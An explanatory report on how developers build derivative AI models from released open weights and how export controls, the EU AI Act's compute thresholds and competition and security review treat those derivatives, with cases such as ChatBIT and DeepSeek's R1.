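# Building on Released AI Models: Export Controls, Security Review and National Competition

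## What it means to build on a released model

Developers who want an AI model rarely train one from scratch. They take a model that another company has released, change it, and use, share or sell the result. Since 2025, the models they most often start from have come from Chinese companies, some with ties to the Chinese state. This matters to export authorities, who decide which technology may leave a country and who may receive it. It also matters to security reviewers, who examine models for dangerous abilities, hidden behaviour and weak safeguards on behalf of governments, laboratories or prospective buyers, and to competition authorities, who watch for markets that a few firms control.

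All of them face the same practical difficulty of finding out where a model came from. The main website for sharing models, Hugging Face, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders there can name the model they started from, but Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that this label is optional, that nobody verifies it, and that over 60% of the models document no parent.

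### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted and that turn an input into an output. "Parameters" means much the same thing. Without its weights a model produces gibberish, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, singled them out in a January 2025 rule. Weights are stored as a file. In April 2024 Meta released a version of its Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and change it.

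An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and everyone else has only hosted access, which means they send requests to a computer that someone else runs, usually through a programming interface (API). A host can log requests, refuse them, or cut a customer off, but a developer who has published the weights can't do any of this to people running their own copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall released weights, and that their holders can train the safeguards away. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while training the model for something else, and standard tests often miss this.

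The privacy risk of using an open-weight model depends on who hosts it. A firm that uses Alibaba's hosted version of its open-weight model Qwen sends Alibaba every request, but a firm that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba nothing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, therefore ties the data-privacy risk to models that Chinese entities host.

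"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though people often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks AI developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data can stay private. The organisation reasons in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its original data.

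Most models that their makers call open fall short of this, and the shortfall is growing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models on Hugging Face. The share of downloads going to models that disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A reviewer who has the weights but not the data can test how a model behaves but can't check what it was trained on.

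Open weights can come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires anyone who distributes a model built on it to begin the model's name with "Llama 3" and to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3 was released needed separate permission.

### The ways of building

The model a developer starts from is the base model. Changing its weights produces a derivative model, which can become the base for another model. This chain of models is called a lineage. The method used to change the weights affects how much of the base model remains in the derivative and whether an outsider could tell.

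Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, to change a model's behaviour or add a skill. The developer copies every weight and then adjusts them slightly. Because the changes are small, anyone who has both files can compare them and see that the models are related. Bin Adil and Aamir do this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated lists.

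A cheaper variant leaves the base alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter. The usual type, LoRA, takes a large table of weights *W* and adds to it the product of two thin tables, *U* and *V*:

*W′ = W + UV*

A table with 8,192 rows and columns holds 67 million numbers. Two thin tables of width 16 hold about 262,000 between them, 256 times fewer, and training changes only those. An adapter contains none of the base model's weights and is useless without them, so its user depends on the label to know which base it fits, and the label can be wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined six public adapters listed for the same Llama model and rejected two, one because it had a different base and the other because it changed almost nothing. A developer can also multiply the two thin tables, add the product permanently to the base model's weights, and save the result in the base model's file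 layout, as *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) did. The saved model then looks like any other fine-tuned model.

Continued pretraining uses a lot of new material to repeat the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers use it to add a language or a technical field. It also starts from a full copy but changes the weights more, so comparing them one by one with the original's becomes less reliable. Coarser patterns last longer, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer.

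Merging needs no training. A developer takes two or more models, usually derivatives of one base, and blends their weights, for example 60% of one and 40% of the other. Because the merged model is close to a weighted average of its source models, someone who has candidate source models can solve for the proportions. In one test, Bin Adil and Aamir came within 0.011 of the proportions that a merged model's makers had published.

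Compression makes a model cheaper to run. The common form, quantization, rounds each weight to fewer digits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 140-gigabyte file to about 35 gigabytes. A model's ancestry remains easy to detect afterward. A 4-bit copy of the French model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The methods in *Witness Overlap* (2026) can usually also identify which of two related models is the parent after rounding to 8 bits. However, *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) examined whether a base model's habits had outlasted several rounds of fine-tuning, and found a direct comparison between the 4-bit base and the 16-bit result uninformative. Together, these results suggest that rounding preserves the evidence of a model's ancestry but obscures what a particular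 fine-tune changed.

Unlike all of these, distillation copies no weights. The developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on them. This requires only hosted access, so a closed model can be a teacher as easily as an open one. Comparing the two models' weight files cannot reveal distillation, so anyone who alleges it (as US companies did of Chinese rivals in 2026) needs other evidence, such as a host's logs.

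Distillation and fine-tuning are often combined. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own model, R1. Comparing weights would reveal that the model was built from Qwen, but not that it was trained on R1's outputs. The European Commission (2025) makes a similar distinction in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. When calculating the compute used to make a merged model, a developer must include the compute used to train its parent models, but a developer who distils a model may leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

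### What a derivative costs

The usual estimate of training compute goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many. That makes six:

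*compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Meta trained Llama 3, which had 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose another developer then fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens, a sizeable set of examples for one trade.

- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The second job is 150,000 times smaller. Meta reported 6.4 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips for the original. Divided by 150,000 that is about 43 hours, so a single machine with eight such chips could do the fine-tuning in an afternoon if it ran as efficiently as Meta's cluster. (Preparing the data and trying things that fail cost extra.)

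The estimate is rough. The Commission also accepts a calculation from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the hours they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With Meta's hours and the 50% share that the Commission assumes in its own examples, this method gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly double the first estimate. The 50% may be too high for Meta's run. But the difference matters because the EU presumes that models above 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and only the hardware method puts this model above that threshold.

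"Mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also complicate the calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines the parameter count in the formula as the number of active parameters. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion for each token, so counting them all would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold.

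None of this significantly changes the ratio of 150,000. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3, that would mean training on about 5 trillion tokens. More generally, rules that count operations or ration chips can cover the training of a large base model but have little effect on the people who build on it.

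### One model, followed to the shop

A model's origin can become harder to trace as others modify and redistribute it. In a hypothetical case, a company releases a 70-billion-parameter model, and a volunteer group rounds its weights to 4 bits and uploads the smaller file. A software firm then trains an adapter on insurance claims while keeping the 4-bit model frozen. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes this technique, called QLoRA. The firm merges the adapter into the model's weights but does not publish the result. Finally, a vendor licenses the merged model, renames it and sells hosted access to insurers.

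| Step | What an export authority could see | What a security reviewer could see | What a competition authority could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A named developer and a public file | All the weights, but probably not the training data | Downloads of the developer's model, without sales |
| Compression | The same model from a new uploader, perhaps in another country | Weights that match the base, and behaviour that may differ a little from what earlier tests found | Downloads that count for the uploader unless someone traces them back |
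| Fine-tuning | Almost nothing: a private file and a few dozen chip-hours | The match with the base, if the firm hands over its weights; the new data, if it hands that over too | A new firm with its own product |
| Renamed product | A domestic company selling a service | Answers to questions | One more competitor |

The export column depends on whether a file is public, because US export law generally does not control published technology and software, a principle known as the published-information exclusion. The exclusion covers the first two steps fairly clearly. The insurance model is harder to classify because its weights are private, even though nearly all of what is in them came from a public file.

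The security reviewer can't trace the model to its source without access to the vendor's file, which would still match the original if anyone could compare them. One remedy is an AI bill of materials, a record of the models, data and software that went into a product, but it helps only as far as the vendor knows what those are and lists them honestly. A model's origin can be unclear even if nobody in the chain hid it. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was Tarsier2-Recap-7b, a video-captioning model that TikTok's parent company ByteDance had fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. Nothing in the new name indicates that it came from an Alibaba model.

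The competition authority must decide whether to credit a product's market share to the firm that offers it or to the developer of the base model. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of concentration, adds up the squares of all the market shares, so a monopoly scores 1. A market split equally among ten insurance products scores 0.1. If all ten descend from one base model and the authority credits its developer, the score is 1. Longpre and colleagues consider both ways of assigning credit valid. They also find a growing layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt other people's models, so the choice affects a lot of downloads. The score of 1 probably exaggerates the base developer's power, because the developer can stop releasing new versions but cannot take back the one that the ten firms already have.

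### "State-linked" and "competition"

Two terms in these debates have several meanings, and arguments go wrong when people slide between them.

A "state-linked" developer may be one that a state owns, wholly or in part, or one that receives state money. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, and that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI. Such support reaches many companies and need not give the state any say in what they do.

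The link may also be a legal duty that applies to a company regardless of who owns it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, and Özcan and colleagues describe them as dealing largely with matters such as content control. Such a duty can affect the model itself, since a model that avoids certain topics to satisfy a regulator may still avoid them after a foreign firm fine-tunes it.

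Finally, a developer may have a military tie through contracts, joint research or supply. Military use of a model does not prove that its developer has such a tie. Chinese military users allegedly adopted Meta's open-weight models in breach of the licence, but that did not make Meta their supplier.

Official lists do not settle which meaning applies. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese developer Z.ai on its Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. Z.ai is a spin-off of Tsinghua University, but a university spin-off is not necessarily state-owned. The listing restricts what others may send to Z.ai but does not in itself forbid anyone to download what Z.ai publishes. Broad statements about Chinese policy help even less. *China's AI Policies* (2026) describes a central government that coordinates the industry more actively than Washington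 does. That may well be right, but it describes the industry as a whole and does not distinguish one company from another.

"Competition" can mean rivalry between firms, which involves prices, market shares and whether newcomers can enter the market, or rivalry between countries. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, uses the second sense when it describes cheap Chinese models as a way into developing economies that could secure future revenue there. The same business decision can help competition between firms while hurting a country's position. Airbnb, for example, uses the Chinese model Qwen in its customer-service chatbots because it is cheap and about as capable as leading US models. Airbnb gains another supplier at a lower price, but an American company has also strengthened a Chinese rival's position. A rule that prevented this would leave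 Airbnb with fewer suppliers to choose from.

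## 2022 to 2024: the first open model families and the first rules for derivatives

Researchers had been fine-tuning existing models for years before 2022, mostly small ones for narrow tasks. The practice reached the general public in August 2022, when the London company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into an image. The model ran on a good gaming graphics card, and within months hobbyists had trained versions of it for particular art styles, cartoon characters and real people, and were sharing them online. The licence allowed most of this. It banned some uses, including harming minors and giving medical advice, and required anyone who distributed a derivative to attach the same bans. This was an early rule for derivatives, but it was only contractual, and Stability AI had no practical way of finding most of the people it applied to.

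### Llama and its descendants

The first big family of open large language models reached the public through a leak. In February 2023 Meta announced Llama, four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept spreading.

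Building on Llama was very cheap. In March a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. The data cost under $500 and the training under $100, and the result, Alpaca, followed instructions in a way that plain Llama did not. Later that month a team from Berkeley and other universities made Vicuna by training a 13-billion-parameter Llama on about 70,000 of people's conversations with ChatGPT, for roughly $300. Meta's licence did not let the team pass on Llama's weights, so they published a file of the differences between Vicuna's weights and Llama's. The file was useless alone, but adding it to Llama's weights produced Vicuna, and since the leak anyone could get Llama's weights.

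In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA. The next month Meta released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use, under a licence that banned using the model's outputs to train other language models. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta dropped the ban and instead required any model trained on Llama's outputs to have a name beginning with "Llama". Few other licences at the time required a model's name to show what it was built from.

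### A military derivative

Meta's usage policy for Llama also prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper from that June in which six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model they had built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The team had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

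Meta said that the use was unauthorised and that a single outdated model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI. Within days it allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

The case made derivatives a security question, although the reported training set was tiny. If each record ran to 500 tokens, the researchers used about 50 million tokens, or one 40,000th of the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2.

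### What does a release add?

Whether Meta was to blame for ChatBIT depends partly on what the researchers would have done without Llama. In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had argued for judging any open release this way in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Anyone claiming that a release is dangerous should first name the threat, then assess how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The marginal risk is what the release adds beyond that. For example, a chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen adds little risk if a library book already explains it.

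Some evidence supported the argument. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites exercises in which teams planning a biological attack did about as well without a language model as with one. The marginal risk also looks small in the ChatBIT case, since Alibaba had released Qwen models of a similar size in 2023 and the researchers could have started from those instead.

One critic, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a new technique may bring out a dangerous ability after a model's release, when it is too late to withdraw the weights. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, also thought open models were weak at sophisticated hacking partly because little of the relevant training data is public. He worried that a government could fine-tune a model on its own collection of exploits, giving it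 abilities that a test of the released model would not show.

The baseline also shifts, because each release becomes part of what is "already available" when people assess the next one. Ten releases in a row might each add very little but together add a lot. Supporters can answer that this is true of all published knowledge, but someone still has to look at the whole series from time to time.

OpenAI and Microsoft had caught hackers with ties to foreign governments using OpenAI's models and cut off their access. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, took the same case as evidence that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

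### NTIA's answer in July 2024

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked NTIA what the government should do about powerful models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the agency advised against restricting them for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence and keep the ability to act later. As CSIS notes, the agency found that it was not yet possible to tell whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

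According to NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, many American open models were better than most closed models made elsewhere, so a rival country's firms could skip the cost of training and spend the money on products. Its government could move subsidies to other technologies, and its army could run the models without any American company seeing. This would undercut US limits on chip exports, which aim to make training such models hard. Withers made the same point more bluntly, saying that Chinese laboratories could download models that the chip controls might have stopped them from training.

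But NTIA also saw a drawback to restricting open models. Building an AI industry takes years and a great deal of money, and countries with access to good American models might build on those instead. That would help the United States set standards and might make those countries less interested in models from its rivals. CSIS added a military argument for open weights, which is that an army that builds on them can hire a different company to retrain the model later. The US Army had once turned down a helicopter bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper, over requirements meant to secure that kind of independence from a supplier.

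NTIA acknowledged that it did not know how much American open models were helping rival militaries. Its case for openness also depended on other countries preferring American models. Withers proposed encouraging the release of models level with China's or slightly ahead of them, and discouraging the release of the very best. This compromise made the dependence explicit, and it would work only while the United States kept its lead.

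### California's threshold

California came close to making developers of large models responsible for harm caused by derivatives. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models and their derivatives from causing mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from an event such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

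Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the original developer's duty of care extended to the derivative. Supporters of open models objected mainly to this extended duty, because a company that has published its weights can't supervise what strangers do with them. The bill's defenders replied that it required only reasonable care and covered very few models. Meta's largest Llama at the time, with 405 billion parameters, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well short of the threshold for a covered model.

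Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. ChatBIT would have supported his point, because its base model was hundreds of times too small for the bill to cover.

### The EU's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its duties on a model's "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and first puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. (One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed image generator with a billion parameters, about the size of Stable Diffusion.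 It lands almost exactly on the line.)

Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

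The exemption also depends on the licence. Meta's licence does not qualify, because the Commission excludes licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. The first Llama's research-only terms would not qualify either. It is less clear whether Stable Diffusion's list of banned uses would disqualify it, because the Commission accepts narrow, proportionate safety restrictions. A Chinese developer that releases a mid-sized model under a permissive licence can qualify, and EU officials may then have nobody inside the EU to ask about the model.

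### One third of the original compute

The Act does not say when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission addressed this in July 2025 with the one-third rule described in the background section. It treats the use of that much compute to modify a model as a sign that the change has significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

For ordinary fine-tuning the test reduces to something simple. With *P* parameters, *D* tokens in the original training and *d* tokens in the new training, the share is:

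*6Pd ÷ 6PD = d ÷ D*

Model size cancels out, so a modifier crosses the threshold only by training on a third as much text as the original developer did. The table applies this to Llama 3 (70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens), starting with the fine-tune from the background section.

| Further training | Operations | Share of original | Over one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens (examples for one trade) | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0007% | No |
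| 100 billion tokens (for instance, to add a language) | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.7% | No |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²³ | 6.7% | No |
| Just over 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33.3% | Yes |

The trade fine-tune would have to be 50,000 times larger to count. Adapters need even less computation than full fine-tuning, and simply rounding the weights to fewer digits requires no training. The computation in the last row would take about 2.1 million H100 chip-hours at the efficiency Meta achieved, and a company that can afford that is close to being able to train its own model.

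If the original developer keeps its compute figures secret and a modifier cannot estimate them, the modifier must use a fixed limit. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The second limit, 3.3 × 10²², is low for a large model. If it applied to Llama 3 because the original compute was unknown, the 100-billion-token run in the table would exceed it, and the modifier would have duties that it would not have if the compute were known.

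A company can also become a provider without training anything. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution and use, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that putting one's own brand on someone else's model should have the same effect. Their reading of the Act, which the Commission has not adopted in its guidelines, would cover the renamed insurance product in the background section.

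Modifiers who cross the threshold need to document only their own changes and data. If the base model has systemic risk, they also take on the full safety duties.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. An amending law took effect in July 2026, but *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to how open models or modifiers are treated.

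### Is a third the right test?

The case for the threshold is mostly practical. A small firm can work out in a minute whether it is covered, and the answer is nearly always no. The European Commission says this is the purpose, because it wants most developers to be free to build on existing models. Hugging Face alone hosts hundreds of thousands of derivatives, and no regulator could read a file on each. Because the threshold is relative, it also treats small and large base models alike. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold today, but calls it forward-looking because it expects people to use more compute to modify models.

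The argument against a compute threshold is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with about 800,000 examples. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens and was used twice, that is less than a thousandth of the 18 trillion tokens used to train the Qwen base model, yet it turned an ordinary model into a strong reasoner. Harmful changes can also take little compute. Hacker and Holweg imagine someone fine-tuning a model with systemic risk on hate speech. The original developer did not make the change, and the fine-tuner used too little compute to become a provider, so nobody has to assess the new model's risks.

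The two authors would keep the one-third rule but add "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier who found a major new risk would become a provider regardless of how much compute they had used. This would cover the hate-speech model in principle, but it would also require reviews from firms with low-risk uses, such as fine-tuning on invoices. It also relies on modifiers to report their own risks, which people who remove safeguards on purpose are unlikely to do. The one-third rule seems a reasonable way to decide who must do the paperwork, but it hardly helps to find dangerous derivatives.

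According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's draft of the test would also have made someone a provider if their additional training took a model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the first time, which would have stopped companies from splitting a large training run between them. The final rules on modifiers leave this out. For example, a company that adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to someone else's model of 9 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, but uses only 22% of the original compute.

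Derivatives below the threshold can still face rules because of how people use them. A company that uses a fine-tuned model to screen job applicants or score borrowers can become the provider of a "high-risk system", with duties to test and document it, however little training was involved. The July 2026 amendment postponed most of those duties to December 2027.

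## January to May 2025: an export rule that exempted published weights

The European rules determine who is responsible for a model, while US export law controls who may receive one. Before January 2025, US law did not require a licence to export model weights as such. The Biden administration introduced that requirement in January, during its last week in office, but exempted weights that the public could download. A week later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that performed close to the level of the best American models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies had to start complying.

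### What counts as an export

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes how three departments divide the work of export control. The Treasury runs sanctions, which can freeze a party's assets. The State Department licenses weapons. The Commerce Department, through BIS, licenses "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that also have military or police uses. Most AI falls into this category. BIS keeps a control list and gives each entry an export control classification number (ECCN). An American item not on the list can still need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

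Shipping a chip to Malaysia is an export, and so is emailing a file there. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, because people can take home what they have learned. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, but AI laboratories employ many researchers on temporary visas.

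Published technology and software fall outside the export regulations, so nobody needs a Commerce licence to send them anywhere. Material counts as "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance in a library or on an open website. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, so the model fits this definition easily. Llama fits less neatly because its licence attaches conditions to redistribution.

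The exclusion is older than the encryption disputes of the 1990s, but those disputes showed how hard it is to apply to software, which people can both read and run. The government then classified strong encryption as a munition. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing the source code of several ciphers, but not a floppy disk with the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish his own cipher, sued in 1995. A federal district court and then, in 1999, an appeals court agreed that source code is speech under the First Amendment. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. From January 2000 people could post encryption source code online if they told the government where it was.

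The government has never given up its claim that it controls encryption software for what the software does and not for any informational value. The claim is still in a note in the control list, and the note reappears in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the control on model weights. BIS could have written a similar note for weights, which are even less readable than source code, but it chose to treat published weights like other published information.

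### The control on weights

Most of the rule concerned chips. Its new entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models whose training took 10²⁶ operations or more. The count included later fine-tuning but not the work of collecting and preparing data. BIS used compute as a stand-in for ability, and expected models above the threshold to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. It did not try to control smaller models, because they were already on servers all over the world and foreign developers had their own.

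Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS planned to approve most applications for 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and to refuse most others. An exception let American and allied companies, if they met security conditions, keep weights without a licence in most of the world, though not in China. They could also employ foreign researchers without getting a licence for each one.

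The control also covered models made abroad. If a company in Shanghai had used chips made with American technology to train a closed model above the threshold, it would have needed an American licence to send its own weights to Singapore. BIS had no obvious way to enforce this against a firm that did no business in the United States.

Hosted access stayed free of new limits, so customers abroad could keep using the most advanced closed models without holding the weights. (The government took a different course in June 2026, when it applied export controls to a hosted model.)

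The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model whose training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being, citing translation apps that small firms had built on open weights and the chance for outside researchers to test the models. Like NTIA six months earlier, it left room to act later if the risks grew.

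### Closed models, open models and what lies between

Under another exemption, a closed model needed no licence if it was less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal a model worse than one that was free to download. Developers could classify their own models or rely on an opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the exemption's threshold would rise as developers published larger models.

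BIS described this exemption in two ways that do not always agree. Its explanation compared how powerful the models were. Its summary of the legal entry compared operations: a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one. If better models simply take more compute, both tests give the same answer, but an efficient open model separates them. DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier model V3, which activates 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

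*6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

That is one-thirtieth of the threshold. A closed American model trained with 10²⁶ operations that was slightly worse than R1 would have been exempt if BIS compared models by capability, but arguably not if it compared them by training operations.

BIS also exempted private models built from public weights, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations in the floating threshold, whichever was higher. This allowance was nearly 500,000 times what the background section's fine-tune of Llama 3 would take.

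The allowance also made no practical difference in January 2025, because a derivative came under the control only if the base model's training and the extra training together reached 10²⁶ operations. A developer who started from the largest Llama model (3.8 × 10²⁵) and used the whole allowance of 2 × 10²⁵ would have reached 5.8 × 10²⁵. The allowance would have mattered only once someone had published a model trained with roughly 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Like the EU's one-third rule, it used compute to determine when a derivative had become a new model.

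### DeepSeek's R1 and its mixed descendants

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. R1 showed this working to users, while OpenAI's o1, which had introduced the approach to the public in September 2024, hid most of it. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, compared with 79.2% for o1.

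The main method was reinforcement learning. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, and a program gave each one a reward *r*, largely by checking whether the final answer was right. The training software then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

*advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek trained an early version with this method alone, and its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. For R1 itself, the company added hand-picked examples, partly to make the working easier to read.

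DeepSeek published six smaller models at the same time. It had fine-tuned four of them from Qwen models, including the R1-Distill-Qwen-32B described earlier, and two from Llama models. Three-quarters of the training examples were worked solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek also tested whether a small model needed examples from a larger one. When it applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the model scored 47% on the AIME. Fine-tuning the same base model on the examples from R1 produced a score of 72.6% and took much less computation.

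The larger Llama version, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, scored 70%. Its weights came from Meta and its way of reasoning from DeepSeek, so a law that sorted models by nationality would have to specify which company's contribution counted. Export law didn't have to settle this, because Meta had published the base model and DeepSeek published the fine-tuned one. Even if DeepSeek had kept its weights private, the American allowance would have covered the model. If the fine-tuning used as much data as the previous section assumed for the Qwen version, it took about 6.7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/3,000 of the limit.

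Investors noticed R1 before most legislators did. DeepSeek had put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that time.

### The open-weight paradox

Critics of the American approach saw a paradox in controlling closed American models while open ones of similar ability circulated freely. That is a little unfair, because BIS had exempted closed models weaker than the best open one to avoid this mismatch. The criticism is stronger when applied to the rule's different treatment of private sharing and publication. A company with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to one hospital in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused it. The same company could have posted those weights on Hugging Face, for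 anyone to download, without a licence.

Laboratories probably would not give away such an expensive model just to avoid paperwork, as BIS could argue, but many companies publish weights for other reasons, such as winning users. The exemption was safest while open models stayed well behind closed ones.

A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have prohibited exporting AI models, including open ones, to China and importing them from there. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes such controls because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and intermediaries could still pass the files on, as they have done with chips. The article proposes that developers assess each model before release, under independent oversight, and give the riskiest ones only to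 vetted researchers. This would also reduce misuse inside the United States, which an export ban can't do. The proposal would not affect models that Chinese companies release from China.

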